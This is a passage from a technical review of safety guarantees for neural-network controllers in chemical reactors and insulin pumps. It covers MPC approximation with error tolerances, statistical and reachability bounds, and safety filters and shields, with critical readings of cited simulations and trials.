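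Krausch and colleagues used the network's errors on validation data to set error bounds of 0.01 for biomass and volume and 0.001 for substrate and product. The network's mean absolute error was 0.0012, so the smaller bounds can hold only if its errors for substrate and product are below average. More importantly, the largest error in a random sample is only an estimate of the largest possible error, and this sample came from the same equations as the simulated fermenter. The test therefore included only two sources of mismatch, wrong parameter values and the network's imperfect fit. They plan to test on real parallel bioreactors, where the equations themselves may also be wrong.

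### The plant as network plus disturbance

Other proofs for learned models depend on the same assumption. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) designs a tube MPC for a pH neutralisation process. The controller's model is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The controller must estimate the network's internal state, because that state has no physical meaning and no sensor can measure it. Each output limit therefore needs a margin that covers both the difference between the true and estimated states and the difference between the estimated and planned states. The guarantee holds for a plant that follows the network's equations exactly, apart from disturbances and measurement noise of known maximum size.

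Schimperna and Magni (2023), in *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, also control a pH process and are unusually clear about which guarantees apply to the real plant. They prove that the outputs stay within their limits if the plant behaves like its network model plus a disturbance that settles to a constant. For the real plant, they prove the weaker result that if the system settles, it settles exactly at the desired value.

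Gaussian process models have the same problem. In *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019) require a fixed bound on the prediction error to guarantee that the limits hold. They note that if the tube around the predicted path is instead computed from the model's variance, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

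For linear systems, data can replace part of the assumption. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, calculate the set of plausible parameters from measurements and prove that the limits hold with high probability. They still assume a linear plant with bounded disturbances. A reactor close to runaway is far from linear, and a parameter set fitted to steady operation would be least reliable there.

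## What can be certified about a neural network inside the loop?

Engineers who say they have verified a neural network in a control loop may mean that it closely copies a trusted controller, that it predicts the plant's behavior accurately, or that the whole loop stays within its limits. Only the last is a claim about safety. A close copy repeats any bad dose the original would give, and a predictor that is accurate on average can still be wrong in the few situations that matter most.

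*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) surveys how control engineers use networks. Engineers train a network to copy a model predictive controller (MPC) when they have a reliable model but the MPC built on it takes too long to compute. They train a network as the model when they have data from the plant and want to design a controller from it.

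### Copying an MPC within a stated tolerance

An MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for a small processor. Engineers can instead solve the problem in advance for many states and fit a network to the best actions. The network then computes an action from a measurement in only a few milliseconds, but its actions always differ slightly from the best ones.

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, deal with this error by changing the MPC before they copy it. They design the MPC so that the limits hold even if every action is off by up to a chosen amount $\eta$:

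$$x(t+1)=f\big(x(t),\,\pi_{MPC}(x(t))+d(t)\big),\qquad |d(t)|\le\eta.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $f$ is the model of the plant, $\pi_{MPC}$ is the MPC's action and $d$ is the error in that action. If a network's action is always within $\eta$ of the MPC's, its copying error is one possible $d$, so the proof for the MPC also covers the network.

The tolerance has a price. An early error can grow as the plan goes on, so the MPC has to respect tighter limits further into the future. At step $k$ of the plan, it shrinks every limit by the fraction

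$$\epsilon_k=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$, and $\rho$ describes how slowly feedback removes a difference between two paths.

Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, in which the controller adjusts the coolant flow to hold an unstable steady state. They chose $\eta=0.0051$ for a flow that ranges from 0 to 2, so the network may be off by up to about 0.25% of the range. With $\epsilon=0.0022$ and $\rho=0.9913$, the limits at the end of the 180-step plan are 27% closer to the steady state. This small tolerance was still an advance, because an older way of tightening the limits would have allowed an error of at most $10^{-41}$, which no network could achieve.

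### Checking the copy by sampling

Nobody can guarantee before training that a network's actions will stay within $\eta$ of the MPC's, so Hertneck and colleagues test the network afterwards. They start the simulated reactor from a random state and let the network control it until it reaches a small region around the steady state, where a simple linear controller is provably safe. A run passes only if the network's action differs from the MPC's by at most $\eta$ at every step.

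If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ independent runs pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true probability $\mu$ of passing. With confidence of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu\ge\tilde\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}.$$

In the reactor study, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed, so about 45 failed. Subtracting 0.87 percentage points for sampling error gives 99% confidence that the network keeps the simulated reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of random starting states.

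Hoeffding's inequality is needlessly cautious here. It would require about 26,500 runs without a failure to show a 99% pass rate, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound requires 459. With the actual results, the Clopper-Pearson bound would raise the certified rate from 99% to about 99.8%. The true safety rate may be even higher, because a run counts as a failure if the network deviates too far from the MPC, even when the reactor stays within its limits.

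The procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, including solving 1.6 million optimisation problems for training. The network computed an action in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC.

The guarantee assumes that the model $f$ is exact. In principle the tolerance could also absorb some model mismatch, but it is too small to absorb much. The steady coolant flow is 0.785, so a valve that delivers 1% more than the controller commands is off by 0.0079, which exceeds the whole tolerance even if the network makes no error.

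### Copies tested on people

One team encoded the University of Virginia's MPC for insulin into a network called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each version for a 20-hour session in a hotel, in random order. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the MPC, and time below 70 mg/dL was 2.0% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the MPC's computation.

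When the two versions received identical inputs, their doses differed by 0.031 units per hour on average, or less than 0.003 units per five-minute step. This is a very close match, but an average can hide rare large errors. It would be the same if the network matched the original exactly in 99 steps out of 100 and was off by 3.1 units per hour in the other. Hertneck's proof requires a limit on the largest difference and an original controller proven to tolerate such differences.

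No serious adverse events occurred with either version. But there were only 15 sessions, so the true rate of such events could be as high as 18% per session at 95% confidence. The trial is good evidence that the network behaves like the original in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

A second system, AIDANET, uses a much smaller network. It takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026). It is therefore small enough to run on existing devices. When researchers compared its doses with the original algorithm's, 99% of the small automatic doses differed by less than 0.0317 units.

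At one dose every five minutes, about three doses a day would fall in the remaining 1%, and the percentage doesn't limit how large their errors can be. Small errors can also add up. If every dose in a day were 0.0317 units too high, the patient would receive about 9 extra units, although a feedback controller would normally detect falling glucose and compensate.

Rodrigues and colleagues also report that the network never deviated from the original when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. That is reassuring, but matching the original there is probably the easiest part of the task, since an insulin controller normally stops the pump at such levels. The doses that cause low glucose come an hour or two earlier, when glucose is still normal or high.

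In the clinical trial described in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent seven days with AIDANET and seven with their usual treatment, at home and with no restrictions on daily life. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual treatment, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% and 0.9%, respectively. Six participants are too few to conclude much from either difference. The comparison also can't show how well the network copies the original controller, because the participants' usual treatment was a commercial hybrid system.

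### A faithful copy has the same blind spots

If a model predictive controller (MPC) underestimates a patient's sensitivity to insulin and sets too large a dose, a network that copies it perfectly sets the same dose. The network will still pass every test that compares it with the MPC, because its copying error is zero.

A tolerance for wrong actions can cover some kinds of model error. If insulin is 20% more effective than the model assumes, a dose of 1 unit acts like 1.2 units, which is equivalent to an input error of 0.2 units. That is about six times the 0.0317 units that covers most of AIDANET's copying errors. An error bound for insulin doses doesn't describe an unannounced meal, however, because the meal raises glucose directly.

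Copying an MPC into a network also makes the model harder to correct. If engineers learn that a reaction rate in an MPC is wrong, they can change one number, and the next optimisation will use it. A network has the old value built into thousands of weights, so the engineers have to solve the training problems again with the new value, refit the network and repeat the validation.

### Bounding a network's prediction error

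When a network serves as the model inside an MPC, there is no trusted original to compare it with, so it must be judged by how well it predicts the plant in situations absent from its training data. Wu, Christofides and colleagues (2024) note in *A tutorial review of machine learning-based model predictive control methods* that early stability proofs simply assumed a bound on the error that may not hold for a real network.

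Wu, Rincon and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes*, derive a bound for recurrent networks from learning theory. They bound the generalisation error, meaning the average error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. With $m$ training sequences, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{average new error}\le\text{training error}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}+O\!\left(L_r\,d_y\,\frac{M B_X\big(\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,t}+1\big)}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

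The middle term accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative, and the last term accounts for the network's flexibility. The last term derives from how closely the best network of a given kind could match a random sequence of plus and minus signs. If such a network could match pure noise, a small training error would be no evidence that the trained network had learned anything about the plant.

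In the last term, $t$ is the number of time steps in a sequence, $d_y$ is the number of outputs, $B_X$ limits the size of the inputs, and $L_r$ limits how steeply the error measure can change. The symbol $O$ hides a constant factor. The network's weights enter through

$$M=B_V B_W\,\frac{B_U^{\,t}-1}{B_U-1},$$

where $B_W$, $B_U$ and $B_V$ limit the sizes of the weight matrices for the inputs, the memory and the outputs.

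More data reduces the last two terms in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so halving them takes four times as many sequences. The factor $M$ can be very large. In the reactor that Wu, Rincon and colleagues study, one sampling period contains 100 time steps, so the fraction in $M$ is about 10 if $B_U=0.9$ but about 400 million if $B_U=1.2$. In a network with 50 neurons, the typical memory weight is only 0.02 even when $B_U=1$. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining which changes reduce the error than for computing a margin in degrees.

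The bound also limits only the average error, but a controller depends on the error at the state it has reached. The stability proof applies the bound to individual states, which the theorem does not justify. An average does limit how often large errors occur. If the root mean squared temperature error is 0.1 K, then by Markov's inequality the error can exceed 1 K in at most 1% of cases. However, an optimiser that searches for profitable actions may reach those cases more often than chance would.

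Engineers can also prove properties of the network itself. Bonassi and colleagues describe ways to train recurrent networks so that the influence of the initial memory fades. Two copies that start with different memories but receive the same inputs then end up making the same predictions. This is useful because no sensor can measure the memory. However, both copies could still predict the same wrong temperature.

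### Accurate predictions and an unstable reactor

Wu, Rincon and colleagues connect prediction error with stability through a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, a single number that measures how far the process is from its target state. The MPC chooses actions that the network predicts will reduce $V$. If the network's error is small enough, $V$ also falls in the real process, so the process moves towards the target. The permitted error shrinks as the process approaches the target, because the correction becomes smaller and a given error can more easily reverse it.

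The test used a simulated reactor with a heat-producing reaction and an unstable steady state at 402 K. The controller had to keep the state inside an elliptical region that extends at most 76 K above and below this temperature. Each run lasted 12 minutes and counted as stable only if the state never left this region and also entered a smaller region around the target and stayed there.

With more than about 3,000 training sequences, the network's error on held-out data was close to zero, but the share of stable runs from 48 starting states levelled off at about 78%. The other 22% were not necessarily dangerous, since some may only have been too slow to reach the small region that counted as stable. Still, near-zero error on held-out data did not make the loop reliable, even though the simulated reactor had no disturbances and followed the same equations as in training.

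Another of their experiments helps explain why. They trained networks to predict different lengths of time ahead, from a tenth of a sampling period to a full period. The short-range networks had the lowest error on held-out data but gave the worst control. To predict one full period, the shortest-range network has to run ten times in a row, each time starting from its own previous prediction, so its errors accumulate. Networks with longer ranges had higher test errors but raised the share of stable runs to about 90%.

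The theoretical guarantee has a similar problem with time, because it applies to each sampling period separately, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Wu, Rincon and colleagues say that the probability for a whole run is difficult to calculate. With a sampling period of 36 seconds, a day has 2,400 periods, so a 1% risk in each would give no useful guarantee for the whole day. In practice the loop can often recover from a bad prediction, because the MPC receives a new measurement at the next step.

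All of these results assume that the training, test and operating data come from the same distribution. Wu, Christofides and colleagues explain that this assumption suits a process without disturbances or model uncertainty, where engineers least need a margin. It is questionable even in the simulated reactor, because the training data came from runs that swept evenly through the possible states and inputs without a controller. An MPC visits some states far more often than others and sets its inputs to control the process. The same kind of change nearly doubled the error of Lee and colleagues' glucose forecaster once it was used to set the doses.

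*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Using Statistical Machine-Learning-Based Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (2022) applies the same kind of statistical analysis to a learned barrier function, which separates safe states from unsafe ones. This brings the analysis closer to a statement about safety limits, but engineers still have to ensure that the data represent the states the process will visit, including those near the boundary.

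### Enclosing every path of the loop

A reachability proof for a network treats the controller and the plant as one system. The calculation can run forwards from the starting states or backwards from a target state, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) shows how a forward calculation works with a network in the loop. The calculation starts with a box of possible states and encloses every path the plant could follow until the next control step. It then finds every command the network might give for any state in the new box. If the box lies across the border between two decisions, the calculation must follow both. It repeats these steps until the end of the chosen period. If no box touches an unsafe state, the loop is safe over that period for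 all the starting states.

Clavière and colleagues use the example of a collision avoidance system for drones, in which 45 small networks replace lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes. Once a second, the networks choose one of five turning commands. The proof has to show that another aircraft that comes within 8,000 feet never gets closer than 500 feet during the next 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues bound the paths between control steps as well as at each step, because checking only the steps could miss a collision in between. Their model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, so the proof does not cover an aircraft that turns.

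### Why the enclosures grow

The boxes must contain every path, so the calculation rounds outwards at each step, and the extra width carries over to the next. With a network in the loop, this accumulated width can make a stable system look unstable.

Suppose a reactor's temperature is $x_k$ degrees from its target at step $k$, and that without control the difference grows by 10% per step. A network applies cooling $u_k$, so that

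$$x_{k+1}=1.1\,x_k-u_k.$$

If the network's output is always $0.3x_k$, the difference from the target shrinks by a fifth at each step. A temperature that starts within 10 K of the target is within about 1 K of it after ten steps.

A simple calculation would bound $x_k$ and $u_k$ separately. At the start, $x_k$ lies between −10 and 10 and $u_k$ lies between −3 and 3, so the calculation must allow for $x_k=10$ with $u_k=-3$, which gives 14 K. That combination can't happen, because the network cools the reactor when it is hot, but the separate intervals omit this link between $x_k$ and $u_k$. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) notes that directly joining a tool for networks to a tool for plants can produce overly cautious results for a closed loop.

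Their method preserves part of the connection. A program called CROWN finds two linear functions of the state, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it. In the reactor example, these might be $0.3x-0.5$ and $0.3x+0.5$. The table shows how far from the target the enclosure extends with and without this information, and what happens if the growth factor of 1.1 is uncertain:

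| What the calculation uses | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for state and cooling | 14.5 K | 324 K | over $10^{15}$ K |
| Linear bounds, growth factor 1.1 | 8.5 K | 3.3 K | 2.5 K |
| Linear bounds, growth factor 1.0 to 1.2 | 9.5 K | 6.7 K | 5.0 K |
| Linear bounds, growth factor 0.9 to 1.3 | 10.5 K | 15 K | 60 K |

The very large numbers in the first row come entirely from the method of calculation. The growth in the last row could be real, because a reactor with a growth factor of 1.3 would drift if the network's output were always 0.5 too low. An engineer who sees only the enclosure can't tell which case applies. If the true factor is 1.3 and the engineer assumed a range of 1.0 to 1.2, the calculation will certify a limit of 5 K that the reactor can exceed.

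Jafarpour and colleagues keep the calculation fast by simulating a single system with twice as many state variables, which track the lower and upper ends of each interval. They also divide the starting box into smaller ones, because the linear bounds fit a network more tightly over a narrow range. But the number of boxes rises quickly. The Bergman model has three state variables and four main uncertain parameters, so cutting each of these seven ranges into ten pieces would give 10 million boxes.

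### From aircraft to glucose

Jafarpour and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simple vehicle and a linear model of a quadrotor. We can't judge from these examples or the collision avoidance system whether an insulin controller or a reactor is safe. The glucose proofs by Shmarov and colleagues use a detailed patient model, but the controllers are PID rules and the body parameters are fixed. In Hertneck's study, the network controls a nonlinear reactor, but the evidence comes from random runs, not from an enclosure of every path.

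Glucose control is harder for these methods in at least two ways. A meal and its insulin affect glucose for many hours, so a proof must cover a long period. A 12-hour proof with five-minute steps must pass through the network 144 times, compared with about 20 times for the aircraft. Many glucose networks also take a long history of measurements as input. For a controller that uses the past two hours, the 24 most recent readings become part of the state, and the enclosure must represent how they are related.

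An enclosure also can't correct for a wrong plant model. If the equations leave out insulin's slow absorption, as the Bergman model does, a real patient's path may lie outside every box.

### Counting failures of the whole loop

Engineers can run the complete loop many times and count how often it breaks a limit, without analysing the network. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while avoiding oncoming traffic. Several learned components decide together when to override the car's basic controller, and the count includes violations caused by errors in any component.

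If $k$ out of $N$ independent runs break a limit, Tabbara and colleagues describe the probability that a new run is safe by the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\;k+1),$$

which has a mean of $(N-k)/(N+1)$. In one of their comparisons, an ensemble of five learned safety functions had two failures in 50 runs. This gives a mean of 94%, but the lower end of the distribution matters more for safety. With 95% confidence, the probability of a safe run is at least 88%. If 40 out of 1,000 runs had failed, the observed rate would be the same, but the lower bound would be about 95%.

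The derivation uses conformal prediction but sets the coverage level after counting the failures, whereas the standard theorem requires a level chosen in advance. The lower bound is still valid because it is identical to the Clopper-Pearson bound, which doesn't depend on that theorem.

The formula requires starting conditions drawn at random from those the system will meet in use. The 48 starting states in the reactor study by Wu, Rincon and colleagues were evenly spaced, so their 78% applies to that grid and isn't a known probability in operation. Tabbara and colleagues stress that the count must come from the final controller. They first calibrated their switching rule on runs with an earlier version, then found that changing the rule took the car into states for which its safe controller had little training. Making the rule more cautious didn't always reduce collisions.

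Engineers would have to test the final insulin controller on the real variety of patients, meals and exercise, which a simulator can't fully reproduce. But testing on real patients exposes them to the failures the engineers are trying to count.

The choice of what to sample also affects what the result means for one person. If each run uses a different random patient, a certified safety rate of 96% could mean that every patient has a 4% risk on any given day, or that the controller is safe for 96% of patients and gives the other 4% too much insulin every day. To distinguish these cases, engineers have to run the controller repeatedly on each patient and report each patient's failures separately.

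## Can a filter or a fallback controller stop unsafe actions?

Engineers who can't prove that a learned controller is safe can still use a safety filter, or shield, to check each action before it reaches the pump or valve. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the filter's three parts: a monitor that measures how close an action would bring the system to its limits, a fallback controller that always has a safe action ready, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over.

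The learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor typically uses a model to forecast its effect. If the forecast stays within the limits, the filter passes the action unchanged. If not, the filter reduces the action or replaces it with one from the fallback controller.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL and 0.6 units of insulin are still active from earlier doses. In the filter's model, each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and we ignore food and the body's own regulation. With no further dose, the forecast is 90 mg/dL. If the learned controller proposes 0.5 units, the forecast falls to 65, below the limit of 70. The filter can cut the dose to 0.4 units, which brings the forecast to 70, or block it entirely.

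A fixed cap on each dose is simpler because it needs no forecast, but it doesn't stop doses from accumulating. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues limit adults to 2.5 units per step because a controller that can dose often could kill with large doses. Their steps last nine minutes, so the cap still allows almost 17 units an hour, more than a third of what Zhang and colleagues' virtual patients used in a day.

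### Why the insulin fallback has to act early

The most cautious thing an insulin pump can do is deliver nothing. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, therefore use zero delivery as the fallback for a neural insulin controller. Their patient model shows why this is a weak remedy:

$$\dot G=-p_1G-p_2I+p_3,\qquad \dot I=-k_eI+\frac{k_a}{V_I}x,\qquad \dot x=-k_ax+u$$

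Here $x$ is the insulin under the skin, $I$ is the insulin in the blood, $G$ is glucose relative to its target and $u$ is the pump's output. Setting $u=0$ stops new insulin from entering $x$, but the insulin already under the skin keeps draining into the blood, so $I$ can keep rising for a while after the pump stops.

A filter that waits for low glucose therefore acts too late. In the example above, suppose the filter passes the 0.5 units and stops the pump when glucose reaches 80. About 0.3 units are still active at that point, so glucose falls to 65 anyway.

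Phan and colleagues instead ask whether the fallback could still prevent low glucose. They call a state recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) with the pump off from then on. The filter checks this by simulating zero delivery until glucose reaches its lowest point and starts to rise. The fallback takes over as soon as a proposed dose would make the next state unrecoverable, which can happen while glucose is still normal or high.

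A reactor usually offers stronger remedies than an insulin pump. The polymerisation reactor in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) has a cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger, so the controller can remove heat as well as stop the feed. But unreacted monomer, the raw material for the polymer, keeps reacting and releasing heat after the feed stops, much as insulin under the skin keeps acting after the pump stops. The process therefore limits the adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature the contents would reach if all the monomer reacted without cooling. This limit is a way to check that the reactor can recover without relying on cooling, which failed at T2 Laboratories and was too weak in Louisville.

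For a patient, the nearest equivalent of cooling is raising glucose directly. When glucose drops below 60 mg/dL, Kwon and colleagues' shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate, for example 15 g, but the patient has to be awake to eat it. A pump could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Control Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) includes simulations of a system that delivers both hormones.

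### Learning from blocked actions

In older designs, the trusted fallback controller stayed in charge after it took over. Phan and colleagues return control to the neural network once a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch in the next ten steps. While the fallback is in charge, they also retrain the network by simulating the effects of the doses it would have given and penalising the unrecoverable ones.

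The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. They then tested the original and retrained networks without the filter from 1,000 starting states. The original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained one never did.

This is good evidence that the retraining works, but not that the filter tolerates model error. The filter forecasts with the same equations that simulate the patient, and the controller receives the exact amount of insulin in the blood and under the skin, which a glucose sensor can't measure. The model also covers only the insulin needed between meals, so meals never disturb the forecasts.

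Another of their experiments, on balancing a pendulum, shows that a filter can hide how unsafe a controller is. In one version, the filter replaced each unrecoverable action during training and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller learned from its own blocked action, with a penalty. Across 1,000 test runs, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. Cao and colleagues give a likely reason. If a filter turns different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, they all have the same outcome, so the learner can't tell which was worse.

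Their alternative is to move gradually towards the fallback as risk increases:

$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

For insulin, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, so the formula shrinks the dose. In the example with glucose at 120, a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 reduces the proposed 0.5 units to 0.4. If the learned controller varies its doses randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and we accept a 5% risk of a forecast below 70, Cao and colleagues' formula gives $\lambda=0.4$ and an average dose of 0.3 units. The random variation also shrinks by 40%, so the controller experiments less when the risk is higher.

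The formula allows for randomness in the doses but not for error in the forecast, so engineers would have to add a separate margin for that error. Cao and colleagues tested the method on simulated control problems and a real cart that balances a pole, which respond much faster than a patient does.

### A predictive filter for a reactor

A predictive safety filter looks for the smallest change to the learned controller's action that still leaves a safe way out. At each step it solves

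$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{learned}}\|^2,$$

subject to two conditions. The predicted process must stay within its limits for all $N$ steps, and it must end in a region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The filter applies $u_0$ and stores the rest of the plan. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it follows the stored one. The optimisation resembles MPC, but it doesn't try to maximise production.

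A small reactor model shows why the filter has to plan several steps ahead. Let $T$ be the temperature and $M$ the heat stored in unreacted feed, expressed as the number of kelvins by which it would warm the contents. New feed adds $u$, half of the stored heat comes out at each step, and cooling removes $c$, which is at most 3 K:

$$T_{k+1}=T_k+\tfrac12(M_k+u_k)-c_k,\qquad M_{k+1}=\tfrac12(M_k+u_k).$$

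Suppose the reactor is at 412 K with $M=4$, the limit is 420 K, and the learned controller proposes a feed of $u=16$. With full cooling, the temperature after one step is 419 K, so a filter that checks only one step ahead allows the action. At the next step the reactor reaches 421 K, even with the feed off and the cooling at maximum. A predictive filter cuts the feed to 14.7, so the temperature peaks at 420 K.

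If fouling has reduced the real cooling to 2.5 K per step, the reactor also reaches 421 K with the reduced feed, even though the emergency plan runs as intended. The filter would have to cut the feed to 13.3 to prevent this. It can do so only if its model includes the fouling or its limits include a margin, such as the tubes that engineers calculate for MPC.

### Searching for the largest safe dose

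*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) presents TSODE, a controller that reduces an unsafe dose instead of rejecting it. Its learned rule groups situations by glucose level and trend, and keeps an average reward for each dose in each group. While learning, it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value around each average, with a wider spread for rarely tried doses, and proposes the dose with the highest draw.

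A neural network forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes. A dose passes the filter only if a weighted average of the forecast stays above a set level and glucose does not fall too quickly, with an allowance for forecast error set by conformal prediction. If the proposed dose fails, the filter searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, and gives no insulin if none does. Fixed rules also limit the total active insulin and doses late at night.

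Liu and colleagues tested TSODE on virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, with 30 days of learning followed by 14 days of evaluation. The table gives averages for six adults, with time above 180 calculated as the remainder:

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meal-dose formula | 15.0% | 0% | 85.0% |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 0.7% |
| MPC with Thompson sampling | 75.9% | 23.1% | 1.0% |
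| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 7.4% |

The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, which matches the average of the three adults listed individually in the results. Under TSODE, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.8% of the time. This is far less than under PID or MPC, but it is over two hours a day and more than twice the usual target of 4%. The comparison is weak because glucose was below 70 for more than a fifth of the time under PID and MPC, which suggests they were poorly tuned.

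Liu and colleagues also trained TSODE on two adults and tested it on a third. They report 88.9% of time in range and 3.8% below 70 mg/dL, but they compare these figures with PID results that their table lists for a different patient. For the same patient, PID had 89.3% of time in range and 10.0% below 70 mg/dL. So TSODE reduced time at low glucose without improving time in range.

The design of the filter may explain some of the remaining low glucose. The forecast ends after 30 minutes, before a dose has had most of its effect. The weighted average also gives most weight to the earliest part of the forecast, so a low value near the end has little effect on it. When glucose is high and rising, the controller bypasses the forecast check, leaving only the fixed rules to prevent an overdose.

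### A shield for unfamiliar patients

Kwon and colleagues tested a shield that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead, long enough to include much of a dose's effect. Their learned controllers recommend mealtime insulin and food while background insulin stays fixed. The shield takes the doses the controller rates most likely to be best, pairs each with possible meals, and forecasts glucose for every combination. The forecasting model combines several learned patterns of glucose change and adapts to a new patient by weighting them to fit that patient's recent data.

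Kwon and colleagues added the shield to their eight safe RL algorithms, most of which had done worse on unfamiliar patients than in training. With six of the algorithms, time in range for unfamiliar type 1 patients rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, from 76–81% to 83–86%. With the other two, it fell slightly. The average gain over all eight was 4.5 points. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract come from two algorithms in type 2 patients with pumps.

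The shield works less well with a poor controller because it can choose only among the doses that controller favors. One algorithm kept type 1 patients' glucose in range only 35% of the time, with or without the shield. A simpler shield based on fixed rules sometimes did better with poor controllers, but it often made good ones worse. This simpler shield gave large doses for high glucose, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

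Two design choices also weaken the guarantee. The shield makes a flagged dose less likely, but the controller can still choose it. Kwon and colleagues also switch the forecast check off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary recommendations to eat. The learned controller then acts unchecked in a range where even a small dose can be harmful.

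The forecasts had a root mean squared error of 4.4 mg/dL over two hours, well below the shield's margin of 10 mg/dL. But the test data came from the same simulator and dosing policy as the training data. The error could therefore be much larger once the shield influences the doses, as it was for Lee and colleagues' network. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

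### Limiting RL with MPC

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts a model predictive controller (MPC) between the learned controller and the pump. A neural network learns to predict glucose five minutes ahead. The MPC uses it to simulate 30 dose sequences over half an hour, discards those that lead to unsafe glucose levels, and gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence. The learned controller then trains on the doses that the MPC selects.

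The MPC starts only when the prediction error falls below 15 mg/dL, so the learned controller has no filter early in training, when its doses are likely to be worst. An error of 15 mg/dL is also large for a five-minute forecast. Each forecast becomes the input to the next, and Basu and colleagues warn that this compounds errors. If six errors of 15 mg/dL were independent and simply added up, the typical error after 30 minutes would be about 37 mg/dL. The design has no margin for this error. The paper also gives the lower limit as 70 mg/dL in one passage and 54 mg/dL in another.

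If every simulated sequence is unsafe, a backup rule multiplies the learned controller's dose by

$$\frac{G_t}{112.5}\left(\frac{G_t}{G_{t-1}}\right)^2,$$

with a further reduction at night. Suppose glucose is 80 and was 85 five minutes ago. The multiplier is 0.63, so the pump still delivers almost two thirds of the dose. The rule stops insulin completely only below 54. If glucose has risen from 190 to 200, the multiplier is 1.97, so the backup nearly doubles the dose. One description of the method also treats forecasts above 250 as unsafe, which could trigger the backup in exactly this situation.

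For ten virtual adults, the limiter raised time in range from 70.0% to 72.5%. The gain came from less high glucose, since time below 70 mg/dL rose slightly, from 1.4% to 1.6%. With the limiter, children were in range 55% of the time, compared with 66% on standard therapy with announced meals. They spent less time below 70 mg/dL (3.2% compared with 8.0%), but 16% of their time above 250 mg/dL. The limiter didn't cause the high glucose, because they spent 18% of their time above 250 mg/dL with the learned controller alone.

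### Blending instead of blocking

Tian and colleagues average the doses of a learned controller and an MPC:

$$a=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{MPC}}+(1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{RL}}.$$

A small network sets the weight $\beta$ for each state $s$. The weight starts at 0.999 or higher, so the MPC has almost complete control at first. It falls as the learned controller finds actions with a higher reward, but stays high in states the controller has rarely visited.

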